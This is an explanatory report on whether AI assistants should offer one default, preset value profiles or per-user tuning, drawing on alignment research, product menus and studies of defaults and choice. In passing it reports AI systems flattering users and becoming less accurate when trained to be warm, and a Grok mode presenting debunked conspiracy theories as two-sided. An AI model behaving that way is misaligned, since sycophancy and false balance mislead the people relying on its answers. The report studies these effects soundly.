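# How Many Distinct Value Profiles Should a Deployed AI System Offer?

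## What is a value profile, and what is the choice about?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. A company then trains the model further to answer questions and carry out requests. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems. When a question has a correct answer, everyone should get the same one. Other questions depend on what a person values, and the company has to decide whether its assistant will handle those the same way for everyone, in a few ways that people can choose from, or in a way fitted to each person.

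A woman asks whether to move her father into a care home. He is eighty-four, has started falling, and wants to stay where he is. She has a job and two children. A doctor can estimate his risk of another fall and the care home can quote its fees, but no fact settles how to weigh his wish against her exhaustion, or whether a daughter owes a parent care in her own home.

Under a single default, the behaviour a user gets without choosing anything, she gets the same answer as anyone else. Under a menu of presets, ready-made profiles that the provider writes, she might have picked one named "family duty". The system would then start from what children owe their father and look for ways to keep him at home. The effect of a preset named "personal autonomy" would be harder to predict, because his wish to stay and her wish to keep working are both claims to autonomy. Under per-user tuning, the system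 adapts to her alone, through instructions she has written, its memory of earlier conversations or preferences it has learned from her choices. It might recall that she nursed her mother at home and regretted it, and lean against keeping him at home.

A single default need not take sides. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the assistant should answer most moral questions with context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural views, and take no stance. Products may not do this on family matters. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, including one on filial duty, to assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76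 points more individualist than the international World Values Survey would suggest for the user's country. The gap reached 1.85 points for Nigeria, while the advice for Japan was more collectivist than the survey would suggest. The exact figures deserve little weight because the two scorers agreed only moderately and each dilemma was compared with a single survey item. Advice on arranged marriage, for example, was compared with national attitudes to divorce. But all three assistants were more individualist overall, which suggests that a default can express a view of family duty that nobody chose.

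### Values, tone and shared rules

A value profile is a setting that changes how an AI system weighs contested values or presents contested questions. A tone profile changes only style, such as warmth, humour or length. If a daughter seeking advice about her father's care asks for short, cheerful answers, she is setting a tone profile, and the advice itself should stay the same. Shared rules, such as safety limits and factual accuracy, apply in every profile. Whichever profile she chooses, the system should not misstate what a care home costs or ignore signs that someone is hurting her father.

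*PersonaFactory* (2026) shows one way to keep these layers apart. Its instructions to a model describe a response style under eight headings, including register, warmth and emoji, and rank that style below correctness, safety and the user's explicit requests about format or tone. However, one of the headings is certainty, and how sure an answer sounds is close to being part of its content.

Style and values are also hard to separate in ordinary products. ChatGPT has several selectable personalities, and OpenAI tells users that these guide only how it communicates, but the company's own sample answers also differ somewhat in what they advise. When a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation, the "Efficient" sample recommends choosing one core message and repeating it. The default recommends a slow breath, eye contact and a pause. "Candid" tells the speaker to stop trying to impress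 the audience and help it instead. Some of this may be chance, since a model can give different advice twice in the same style. But OpenAI also describes Candid as giving clear warnings about risks and gaps, and Friendly as giving guidance that helps users make their own decisions. Whether to give a user a verdict at all is a choice about values, and the two personalities might make it differently in the care home case. A candid answer might tell the daughter that she cannot keep this up and should visit two homes this month, while a friendly one might lay out the trade-offs and ask what her father fears most.

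Changing a model's tone can also affect how well it follows the shared rules. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote real chatbot replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. On tests that included medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average than the originals, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief. Three of the models were instead retrained on cold, terse replies and did about as well as before or better, so retraining alone does not explain the added errors.

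*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the choices of four small open models trained towards "thinking" (logic and consistency) or "feeling" (personal values and consideration for others), two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme. The training changed the models' behaviour but barely affected their scores on tests of basic ability. When recommending films, the feeling version of one model asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, compared with 5.9% for the thinking version. Because "feeling" covered more than style, the result is more relevant to personality labels than to a control like ChatGPT's warmth setting, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents as a way to adjust the "vibe".

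It seems best, then, to classify a setting by its effect on answers. If switching it changes what the system advises the daughter to do, it works as a value profile, whatever its label in the menu.

### Why pooled choices yield one set of values

A default gets much of its outlook from a training step known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company gathers many such choices and trains a second model on them. This is the reward model: it takes a question and an answer and returns a score, *r*. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

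P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the daughter's question. Sixty prefer the one that tells her she may put her own life first, and forty prefer the one that tells her to keep her father at home. The formula fits this split with a score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, which doesn't show who the forty were. Training the assistant towards the higher score pushes it towards the majority's answer for every user, including those who agree with the forty. A third answer, balanced enough for both groups to accept, could outscore the other two, but every user would still get the same answer.

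*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that the method fits models to an "average" preference and treats the differences between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) extends the worry to organisations, whose separate policies may be lost in one consensus outlook. Collecting more choices from the same mix of people only makes the estimate of the average more precise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that people also cannot choose a view that nobody shows them.

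The assistant can still adapt when the daughter explains her values, because her explanation is part of the question that the reward model scores. Pooled training shapes the answer she gets when she doesn't explain them.

### Three kinds of pluralism

People who want AI systems to reflect more than one outlook can mean quite different things by it. Sorensen and colleagues give three definitions.

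An *Overton pluralistic* model is meant to present every reasonable answer to a question in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or support from a significant part of the population. The daughter would read the cases for paid help at home, for taking her father in, and for the care home side by side. Long chatbot answers already tend to do some of this, according to work surveyed in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it directly. Somebody still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and too loose a standard produces false balance.

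A *steerably pluralistic* model takes on a view that someone specifies. Given a question *x* and an attribute *a*, which may be a value, a culture or a school of thought, its answer should faithfully reflect *a*. The presets on a menu of value profiles are of this kind. Faithfulness is a stricter test than it sounds. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model with the people it is supposed to reflect, before and after steering:

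Δ = D(default answers, the group's answers) − D(steered answers, the group's answers)

Here D measures the distance between two sets of response frequencies, and Δ is positive only if steering has brought the model closer to the group. A "family duty" preset that made the model condemn every care home would differ sharply from the default but could still fail this test, if many people who prize family duty accept a home once a parent needs nursing at night. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this flattening when an attribute is too broad.

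A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. If half of that population would keep the father at home, half of the model's replies should favour it. This is useful for simulating a survey but would be strange as advice, because two daughters in the same position could get opposite counsel by chance. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that current training reduces this kind of pluralism. On a scale where zero means identical, the distance between the answers of one version of Meta's Llama 2 model and Japanese survey answers grew from 0.40 before the human-feedback stage to 0.55 after it. For GPT-3 the distance grew only from 0.42 to 0.43, and both models are now old, so the finding is better read as a warning than as a measurement of today's systems.

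How many value profiles to offer is mainly a question about steerable pluralism. The alternative is Overton pluralism, in which one answer sets out the reasonable views. The better an answer does this, the less a menu of profiles adds. Wu and Bodhwani treat per-user tuning as a related but separate problem, since predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a population.

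### Who sets a profile, and how the system learns of it

The provider writes the default and any presets. A business customer that builds a product on the provider's model can add instructions, and so can the user. The state acts through law. The *Model Spec* ranks fixed rules first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of the business customer (the "developer"), then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override.

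The business customer therefore outranks the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Within the provider's usage policies, a chain of care homes could run an assistant that favours moving into a home, and the daughter might mistake its advice for an ordinary assistant's. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Governments appear in the *Model Spec* mostly through local laws. OpenAI may adapt the model's behaviour to these laws, but commits to being open about significant changes.

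Profiles also differ in how the system learns what the user wants. The user chooses a declared profile, while the system guesses an inferred one from the user's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* similarly distinguishes information that people provide directly from information that a system infers, for instance in memories it builds from past conversations, and warns that personalisation may feed people's own views back to them. Inference requires no effort from the user, but it can rest on very thin evidence, such as the language of a prompt. Writing in Hindi does not show what a daughter thinks she owes her father. Yet in Jeripity Venkata's audit, with the stated country held constant, Claude's advice turned slightly more collectivist when the prompt was in the country's own language instead of English, and Gemini's turned slightly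 more individualist.

OpenAI's rule lets tone adapt to context, but only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity. In this report's terms, the system may infer a tone profile but needs explicit instructions to adopt a value profile. The rule also makes truthfulness a default that a user can set aside, for example to get invented statistics for a satire. This is looser than requiring accuracy in every profile.

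### The trade-off

More profiles can fit people better, and an average can hide how badly one profile fits. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size. Members of one choose option A with probability 0.8, and members of the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups still chooses A half the time overall, as the people do, but its probability for each group is off by 0.6. Two accurate profiles, each given to the right group, would remove the error. A third would add nothing, because there is no third group. Real populations do not divide so cleanly, but each further profile would probably improve the fit by less than the one before.

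Meanwhile, the drawbacks grow with each added profile. Users have to understand the options and choose among them. The provider has to check the shared rules in every profile, so with eight profiles it must run each safety test eight times instead of once. The evidence behind each profile also gets weaker. A random survey of 1,000 people estimates a percentage with a margin of error of about 3 points. If those people are split evenly into twenty groups, the margin for each group is about 14 points, and a provider could easily build a profile around a difference that does not exist. Adding profiles may also harm society if people who disagree come to rely on assistants that each start from their own side's values.

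With *k* profiles, the balance is

net benefit(k) = fit(k) − cost of choosing(k) − cost of testing(k) − social cost(k)

and another profile is worth adding only while the gain in fit exceeds the rise in the three costs together. The terms do not come in the same units, and they do not fall on the same people. The user enjoys the better fit and spends the effort of choosing, and the provider pays for the testing. Social division, if it occurs, falls largely on people who had no part in the choice, so neither users' demand nor a provider's budget is likely to give it full weight.

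## What do AI products offer now, and how many people change the default?

The profiles AI companies offer differ almost entirely in tone, and the companies publish few figures on how many people choose each one. Most of the evidence on menus is therefore about tone profiles, and it applies only partly to values. If companies offered value profiles and published how many people chose each, the gain in fit would be fairly easy to estimate.

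### The menus

Among the large assistants, ChatGPT has the longest list of presets. Besides the default, a user can pick Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI tells users that none of these changes what the system can do or the safety rules it follows. A new choice applies to every chat, including old ones, but emails and code follow the request instead, and a saved memory that the user likes serious answers can tone down a playful personality. OpenAI also provides four controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each can be set to more or less, or left untouched, so the seven styles, counting the default, make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations.

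Alexa+, the newer AI version of Amazon's voice assistant, offers four styles besides its original one: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Amazon builds each style from five scales, which are expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. The Sassy style includes censored swearing and is unavailable when the children's mode is on. The setting applies to the device, so one person's choice changes the style for the whole household. This matters little for jokes, but it would matter more if the setting also changed how Alexa+ answered questions about what children owe their parents.

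xAI's chatbot Grok launched its own menu with Formal, Socratic and Concise presets and a box for custom instructions, according to LatestLY's *Grok Web New Update*, and Coursera lists the same presets in a comparison of chatbots. Grok also has "companions", animated characters with their own personalities, which xAI's *FAQ* limits to the iOS app. The Socratic preset is hard to file under tone. If it meets the daughter's question about the care home with more questions, she gets no verdict, and she may have wanted one. An earlier Grok setting went further. When Vice magazine reviewed the chatbot's "fun" mode, it gave "both sides" answers about debunked conspiracy theories that the regular mode called false, so a setting with a playful name had changed the facts.

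Anthropic is removing most of its presets. Its *Configure and use styles* describes a menu for its assistant Claude that included Normal, Concise, Formal and Explanatory. Under the plan in *Styles are moving to skills*, the menu disappears, along with every ready-made style except Learning. Styles that users wrote themselves become "skills", which a user calls up by typing a command. These start switched off, so users have to find and enable them again. Anthropic suggests that users who don't want skills describe the behaviour they like in their general instructions.

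Google tailors Gemini more to the individual user. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that draws on a user's instructions, past chats and, with permission, Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Much of this per-user tuning relies on inference. Google released the feature in beta to adults outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Users can also build or adapt "Gems", which *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* defines as customised versions of Gemini for repeated tasks or specialist help.

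Microsoft has twice offered presets and then withdrawn them. In 2023 it gave Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, three tones, which it described as Precise (shorter and more focused on search), Creative (longer and more descriptive) and Balanced (somewhere in between). In July 2024 the selector disappeared for business customers, including BrittneyRobertson (2024), who reported it in *Conversation Styles Missing*, a post on Microsoft's user forum. In another thread, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a customer relayed an explanation from Microsoft's support staff that the company wanted to limit the "cognitive overhead" of choosing and have Copilot set the style automatically. A paying customer replied that Copilot now chose wrongly and gave only creative answers.

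The second attempt, Microsoft's Real Talk, came closer to a value profile than anything else on these menus. Microsoft (2025) announced it as a conversation style that would challenge the user's assumptions "with care". This affects the substance of the advice as well as its tone, because how readily an adviser contradicts the person asking is part of the advice. A reviewer at Windows Latest (2026) asked Real Talk about AI in Windows and got an answer critical of Microsoft. The reviewer attributed this to Copilot's memory that they liked tinkering with Windows. If so, the answer may have reflected the user's views rather than challenged them. Microsoft closed Real Talk in March 2026, calling it an experiment whose lessons would be applied across Copilot.

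### What the companies' rules let users change

The published rules permit much more than the menus offer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets explicit instructions override even truthfulness. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets users ask Claude to swear or give harsh feedback. They may also tell it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided nothing indicates that they are at risk. This changes the advice itself, so it counts as a small value setting. Businesses that build on Claude can change more, such as its name and personality, but a short list of absolute prohibitions stays fixed for everyone. Both companies also have defaults for political questions.

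Anthropic compares Claude to an actor, who can take on different tones and parts while keeping the same underlying values. That comparison fits badly with presets that each give Claude different values of its own, and much better with presets that describe the user's values and have Claude advise accordingly.

Users can already set a value profile by hand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text box, available on free and paid plans, whose contents apply to every chat. The daughter could declare her values there by asking for advice that starts from what children owe their parents. But she would first have to know that the box exists, that she can put values in it, and how to describe her own. A preset would remove most of these requirements.

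### What the usage figures count

The oldest figure comes from November 2023, when Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's search business, wrote on X that "maybe 60-70%" of people used Balanced and about 15% each used Creative and Precise. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) preserves the post. An effective number makes such shares easier to compare. It counts the options on a menu but weights each by its share of use, and equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 70%, 15% and 15%:

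1 / (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.9

Use of the three tones was thus about as concentrated as it would be with two equally popular options. But Balanced was also the default and the fastest, and MSPoweruser reported that it ran on the older GPT-3.5 model while the other two ran on GPT-4. Parakhin's interpretation was that people value speed more than many realise. The shares are rough estimates, and we can't tell from them how many people liked a balanced tone.

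Only one ChatGPT personality has a published usage share. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of all responses before the company retired it in March 2026, after its tendency to mention goblins had spread to other styles. The figure counts responses, so a person who sends a hundred messages a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends one. It also doesn't show how much people used presets overall. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists seven styles on the menu of that period, including Nerdy. If all seven had been equally popular, they would have produced 17.5% of responses, and the effective number for the whole menu, including the default, would have been about 1.5. But Nerdy may have been the most or least popular style, so the true total could be much higher or lower.

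Nerdy was mostly a tone profile, but its instructions also included promoting truth, critical thinking and the scientific method, so someone who chose it for the jokes also got a slight emphasis on those values.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for over a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and took the older model off the menu. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Their complaints influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI cited the Friendly style and the controls for warmth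 and enthusiasm as part of its response.

For every 100 million daily ChatGPT users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. OpenAI does not specify whether the percentage refers to all users or only to those who had access to the model. If it refers to all users, and one in twenty had access, then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so. A count of users also doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers an option. The protest suggests that a small group would have hated to lose GPT-4o, and that group got the model restored and helped to change what everyone else was offered.

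But the episode is weaker evidence for offering more options. GPT-4o had been the default, so its users were defending something they already had and might never have chosen from a list. They were also attached to a whole model, including its abilities, habits and tone. And strong attachment does not show that an option is good for people. In April 2025, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

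Something similar happened on a much smaller scale when Microsoft closed Real Talk. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) asked for it back because it admitted gaps in its knowledge and exposed flaws in reasoning. This is one user's request, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the mode back. But Rawlins praised its candour and disagreement, which are closer to values than GPT-4o's warmth is.

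### Why people keep the default

Psychologists have studied defaults for decades, mostly in areas such as pensions, organ donation and shopping. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, if half of people would opt in to something, about 77% would keep it if it were the default. The effect varied widely between studies, and in a few cases making an option the default lowered its uptake.

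They considered three ways a default can work. It saves effort, it can look like a recommendation, and people come to treat it as something they own, so changing it feels like a loss. Defaults had larger effects when they worked in the second or third way. All three probably operate in ChatGPT. Users have to open the settings to change the personality, a new user may well assume that the company knows which style works best, and someone who has used the default for a year has got used to it. The protest over GPT-4o fits the idea of ownership particularly well.

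Researchers dispute how large these effects are, because journals prefer to publish studies that find something. A later meta-analysis by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), *The effectiveness of nudging*, covered more than 200 studies of defaults and other "nudges" (changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open). It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, along with signs of publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the average to 0.04, which would move a 50% share only to about 52%. That average combines defaults with much weaker measures, such as reminders and information. For the group that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive.

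The figure of 0.68 is therefore probably too high as a general estimate. Yet some defaults have had large effects in everyday life, and journals did not pick these results from dozens of small experiments. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired shortly before, who had to sign up. Many employees accepted the default even though considerable money was at stake. Most people care less about a chatbot's manner, so they have even less reason to look for an alternative.

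A change to ChatGPT gives rough evidence of how few people change a default. Before GPT-5, users generally had to select a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 began using reasoning automatically for some requests. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison took the earlier figures as a sign of how few people had used the old model picker. Publicity around the release may have caused some of the rise, and subscribers could still select the reasoning model by hand. Even so, the increase among free users is hard to explain unless many people had been missing something that OpenAI thought would help them.

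The comparison is limited because these figures concern the quality of answers, not their tone or values. Almost everyone would approve of ChatGPT spending longer on a hard math problem. If ChatGPT guessed that the daughter believed in family duty and adjusted its advice, use of the "family duty" profile would also jump, but that would not show that anybody wanted the profile.

### Do longer menus put people off?

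Microsoft's support staff reportedly attributed the removal of a three-option menu to cognitive overhead. The idea that choice can be a burden draws heavily on a jam experiment in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). The researchers alternated between 24 jams and 6 at a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. The large display stopped 60% of passing customers and the small one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the small one.

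Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of a larger selection was almost zero. The results varied widely, and more choice hurt some people in some settings while helping others.

In *Choice overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 observations to try to explain why the effect of offering more options varies. More options are more likely to cause trouble when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they have to choose something rather than just browse. These conditions matter more than the number of options alone.

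Seven personalities are close to the six jams that sold well, so the number of options alone gives little reason to worry about current menus. Bing Chat's three tones may have confused users because they were also choosing between models, without necessarily knowing it. A menu of value profiles would do worse than a menu of tones on several of Chernev and colleagues' conditions. Anyone can try Cynical for a minute and decide whether it is funny, but the daughter may not know whether "family duty" or "personal autonomy" describes her, and she would have to ask a series of questions under each profile to see how it changes the answers. Even a fairly short menu of value profiles might therefore be too much for some people, though no experiment in these reviews tested that.

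With a default, people who never open the menu don't have to compare options, so adding an eighth preset makes more work mainly for those who do open it. This is a reason to keep a good default however long the menu is. But a default doesn't help people it suits badly if they don't realise there is an alternative.

### Does low uptake mean low demand?

It is tempting to read the small shares as proof that people are content with one setting. But a person uses a preset only if several things are true at once. Suppose that 40% of users would prefer a different style, that 20% of these know about the menu, and that half of those who look find something that suits them. Uptake would then be

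0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 4%

although demand is ten times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the two can drift apart.

Visibility is probably the largest gap. Caswell (2026), in *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on*, counts custom instructions among the features most users ignore, and ChatGPT's personalities are in the same part of the settings. Bing Chat put its tones on a toggle that changed the colour of the screen, and Parakhin estimated that about 30% of people used a tone other than the default. The comparison is loose because the tones also differed in speed and underlying model, but it is consistent with people using controls they can see.

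In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders beside the conversation, for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. They asked them to talk through a stressful week, a nightmare and a problem with leading a team. Participants could set all the sliders beforehand and then move one at each turn. Some kept their settings steady, while others changed them gradually or in response to particular replies. What people wanted depended on the task. Participants valued the control and reported greater trust in the chatbot. They were paid volunteers who had been told to try the sliders, so the experiment cannot show how many people would use them at home.

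That points to a fault in menus that apply one setting to every chat, as ChatGPT's does with personality. A person may want bluntness about a business plan and gentleness about a bad dream, so they could reasonably leave the default alone and ask for a change when they need one. People may also want different values for different topics. The daughter might want advice on her father that starts from family duty, and advice on her career that starts from her own ambitions.

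The figure of 0.1% may also understate demand for GPT-4o, because it leaves out people on the free plan who missed the model. After August 2025, only paying customers could go back to it. Many people who want something other than the default also get it without a preset, by writing custom instructions, relying on memory, or saying "be blunt" in the chat. One customer in the forum thread about Copilot's lost tones noted that typing "creative" or "precise" into a request had the same effect as the old selector. A count of preset use would leave out all of these methods, and the number of people who use them does not seem to be public.

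Other errors can overstate demand for non-default options. Curious users may try a new personality once and forget to switch back, which would inflate its share. Users may also choose an option for reasons unrelated to its label, as some perhaps chose Creative and Precise because they ran on the better model.

The published shares therefore support only the conclusion that most use stays with the default when a company puts a tone menu in the settings. They cannot show how many people would choose a value profile, because none of these companies has published figures for one. A company could find out at modest cost by showing a random sample of users a short menu of value profiles, including the current default, and checking a month later who had kept their choice. It would also need to ask the people who stayed with the default whether they understood what the alternatives would change.

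## How many groups do people's values fall into?

Until a company tests a menu of value profiles on its users, studies of people's judgments can give some idea of how many profiles would be useful. Three presets could serve nearly everyone if the population splits into three groups, but a short menu will fit many people badly if each person holds a different mix of values.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They described each person's values in words, then tested how much they lost by replacing the individual descriptions with two, four or eight shared ones. They call each description a "value profile", but "rater profile" is a clearer name because the description is of a person, not a setting on an AI system.

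### How a rater profile works

The method uses two language models. The first reads some of a person's past ratings, such as answers to survey questions, and writes a list of values that might explain them. The second reads that list and a new question, and gives a probability for each answer the person might choose. For example, when the question was about the morality of not getting a vaccine, the second model gave "moral" a 92% probability if the list stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a 94% probability if the list put the collective good first.

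The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, using ratings that the first model had not seen. For each rating, they calculated the loss −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. They compared the average loss when the model was given no information about the person, when it was given the rater profile, and when it was given the person's past ratings.

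share of information kept = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with ratings)

On US opinion questions this gives (0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829), or 74%. The best rater profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets. But the total was modest, because the model correctly predicted a person's answers to the opinion questions 52% of the time when it knew nothing about the person, and only 62% of the time when it could read up to 32 of their other answers.

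To form groups, the researchers drew 100 rater profiles at random as candidates and had the second model predict the answers to every question under each one. They could then add up L(i, v), the total loss from describing person *i* with candidate *v*, and search for the set *C* of two, four or eight candidates with the smallest value of

Σᵢ min L(i, v), taking the minimum over the candidates v in C

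Each person is scored only against the profile in the set that fits them best. The search replaces one profile at a time with a better candidate until no replacement improves the overall fit. Suppose a man says that the daughter should keep her father at home. If a "family duty" profile gave that answer a probability of 0.8 and a "personal autonomy" profile gave it 0.3, the log losses would be 0.22 and 1.20. He would join the "family duty" group unless his other answers outweighed this one.

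### What two, four and eight groups keep

The four large datasets all concern contested judgments rather than tone. They cover 77 US opinion questions answered by about 10,000 people, toxicity ratings of AI conversations by 160 people, hate speech ratings by 864 people, and a collection of moral judgments. This is the share of information that each number of groups kept:

| Dataset | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Individual rater profiles |
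|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinions | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Toxicity | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral judgments | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

The figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives 51% instead of 56% for two groups on US opinions, which is still just over half. A negative share means the predictions were slightly worse than those made with no information about the person.

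On US opinions and toxicity, two groups gave most of the improvement in prediction, and eight roughly matched or beat the individual profiles. A shared profile can predict a person's ratings better than their own profile, probably because the first model writes each individual profile without checking it, while the grouping step picks whichever candidate best predicts that person's known ratings. Matching the individual profiles is therefore a fairly weak test. Compared with the ratings themselves, eight groups still lost about a quarter of the information on US opinions.

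Two groups were useless for hate speech and moral judgments, and even eight kept less than half of the information. The "raters" in the moral judgment dataset are about 4,500 individual values, rights and duties rather than people, so that result shows that moral considerations are varied but not how many kinds of people there are. For hate speech, Sorensen and colleagues cannot tell whether people's views don't fall into a few groups or whether their search, which had only 100 candidates to choose from, missed the right groups.

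They also tried two smaller datasets. On UK opinions, knowing a person's group predicted their answers no better than knowing nothing about them. On preferences between chatbot answers, which come closest to a choice of profile, the results were too noisy to show which number of groups was best. The group descriptions for that dataset contrasted people who like simplicity with people who like nuanced and comprehensive answers, which is partly a matter of tone.

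In all four large datasets, going from four groups to eight added less than going from two to four. Other researchers have also used small numbers, representing a population with two to four reward models or building each person's preferences from six base reward functions.

### Why demographic groups predict less

The same experiments suggest that profiles based on country, age or sex would work badly, even though a provider often knows a user's country and could ask for the other two. On toxicity, a rater's country kept about 2% of the usable information, compared with 60% for two value-based groups. On hate speech, the best single characteristic was how important religion was to the person, which kept about 13%, compared with 37% for four value-based groups.

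The four toxicity groups differed mainly in how readily people took offence, and each contained a similar mix of sexes, ages, races and countries. People who share a background often disagree about what is offensive, so a profile for that background would not fit many of them.

Political opinion was the exception. On the US questions, people's self-described ideology, from liberal to conservative, kept about 58% of the information, while race kept about 3% and sex about 1%. All the background facts together kept 81%, more than the individual rater profiles did. But ideology is a person's own summary of their opinions rather than a demographic fact like age, so this result supports grouping by values. The two-group solution did not use ideology, yet it produced one group made up almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another made up mostly of liberals.

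In the abstract of the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen calls value-based groups "far more predictive" than demographic groups of the same size. That is true of toxicity and hate speech, but the lead on US opinions was modest, with 69% for four value-based groups against 58% for ideology. The comparison also favours values somewhat, because the method sorts people by their answers to similar questions. To sort new users this way, a provider would first have to ask them questions or observe their choices.

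### How Polis arrives at two groups

A public exercise in 2023 also produced two groups. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed rules and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's proposals using Polis, an online tool that governments have used for public consultations (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). After moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 statements remained, some about values and some about tone, such as friendliness.

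Polis sorted the voters into two groups, yet Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) reported a high degree of consensus on most statements. Huang and colleagues measured division with an index equal to 1 minus the gap between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed. The index is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median statement scored 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% with no passes. The researchers could therefore choose rules that both groups supported and train a single model on them.

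This seems to favour one default, but nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and honest. The researchers left out the hardest part, which is how to weigh one principle against another when they conflict. A value profile would change that weighting.

The number two also owes a lot to how Polis counts. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis*, explain the procedure. The software first reduces all the votes to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together. It then runs k-means, a method that divides points into a fixed number of groups around central points, for two, three, four and five groups. To choose between these, it uses the silhouette score. For one person, this is

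s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the average distance to the others in the same group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. Scores close to 1 mean tight, well-separated groups. Polis adopts the number with the best score once that number has won four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing as votes arrive.

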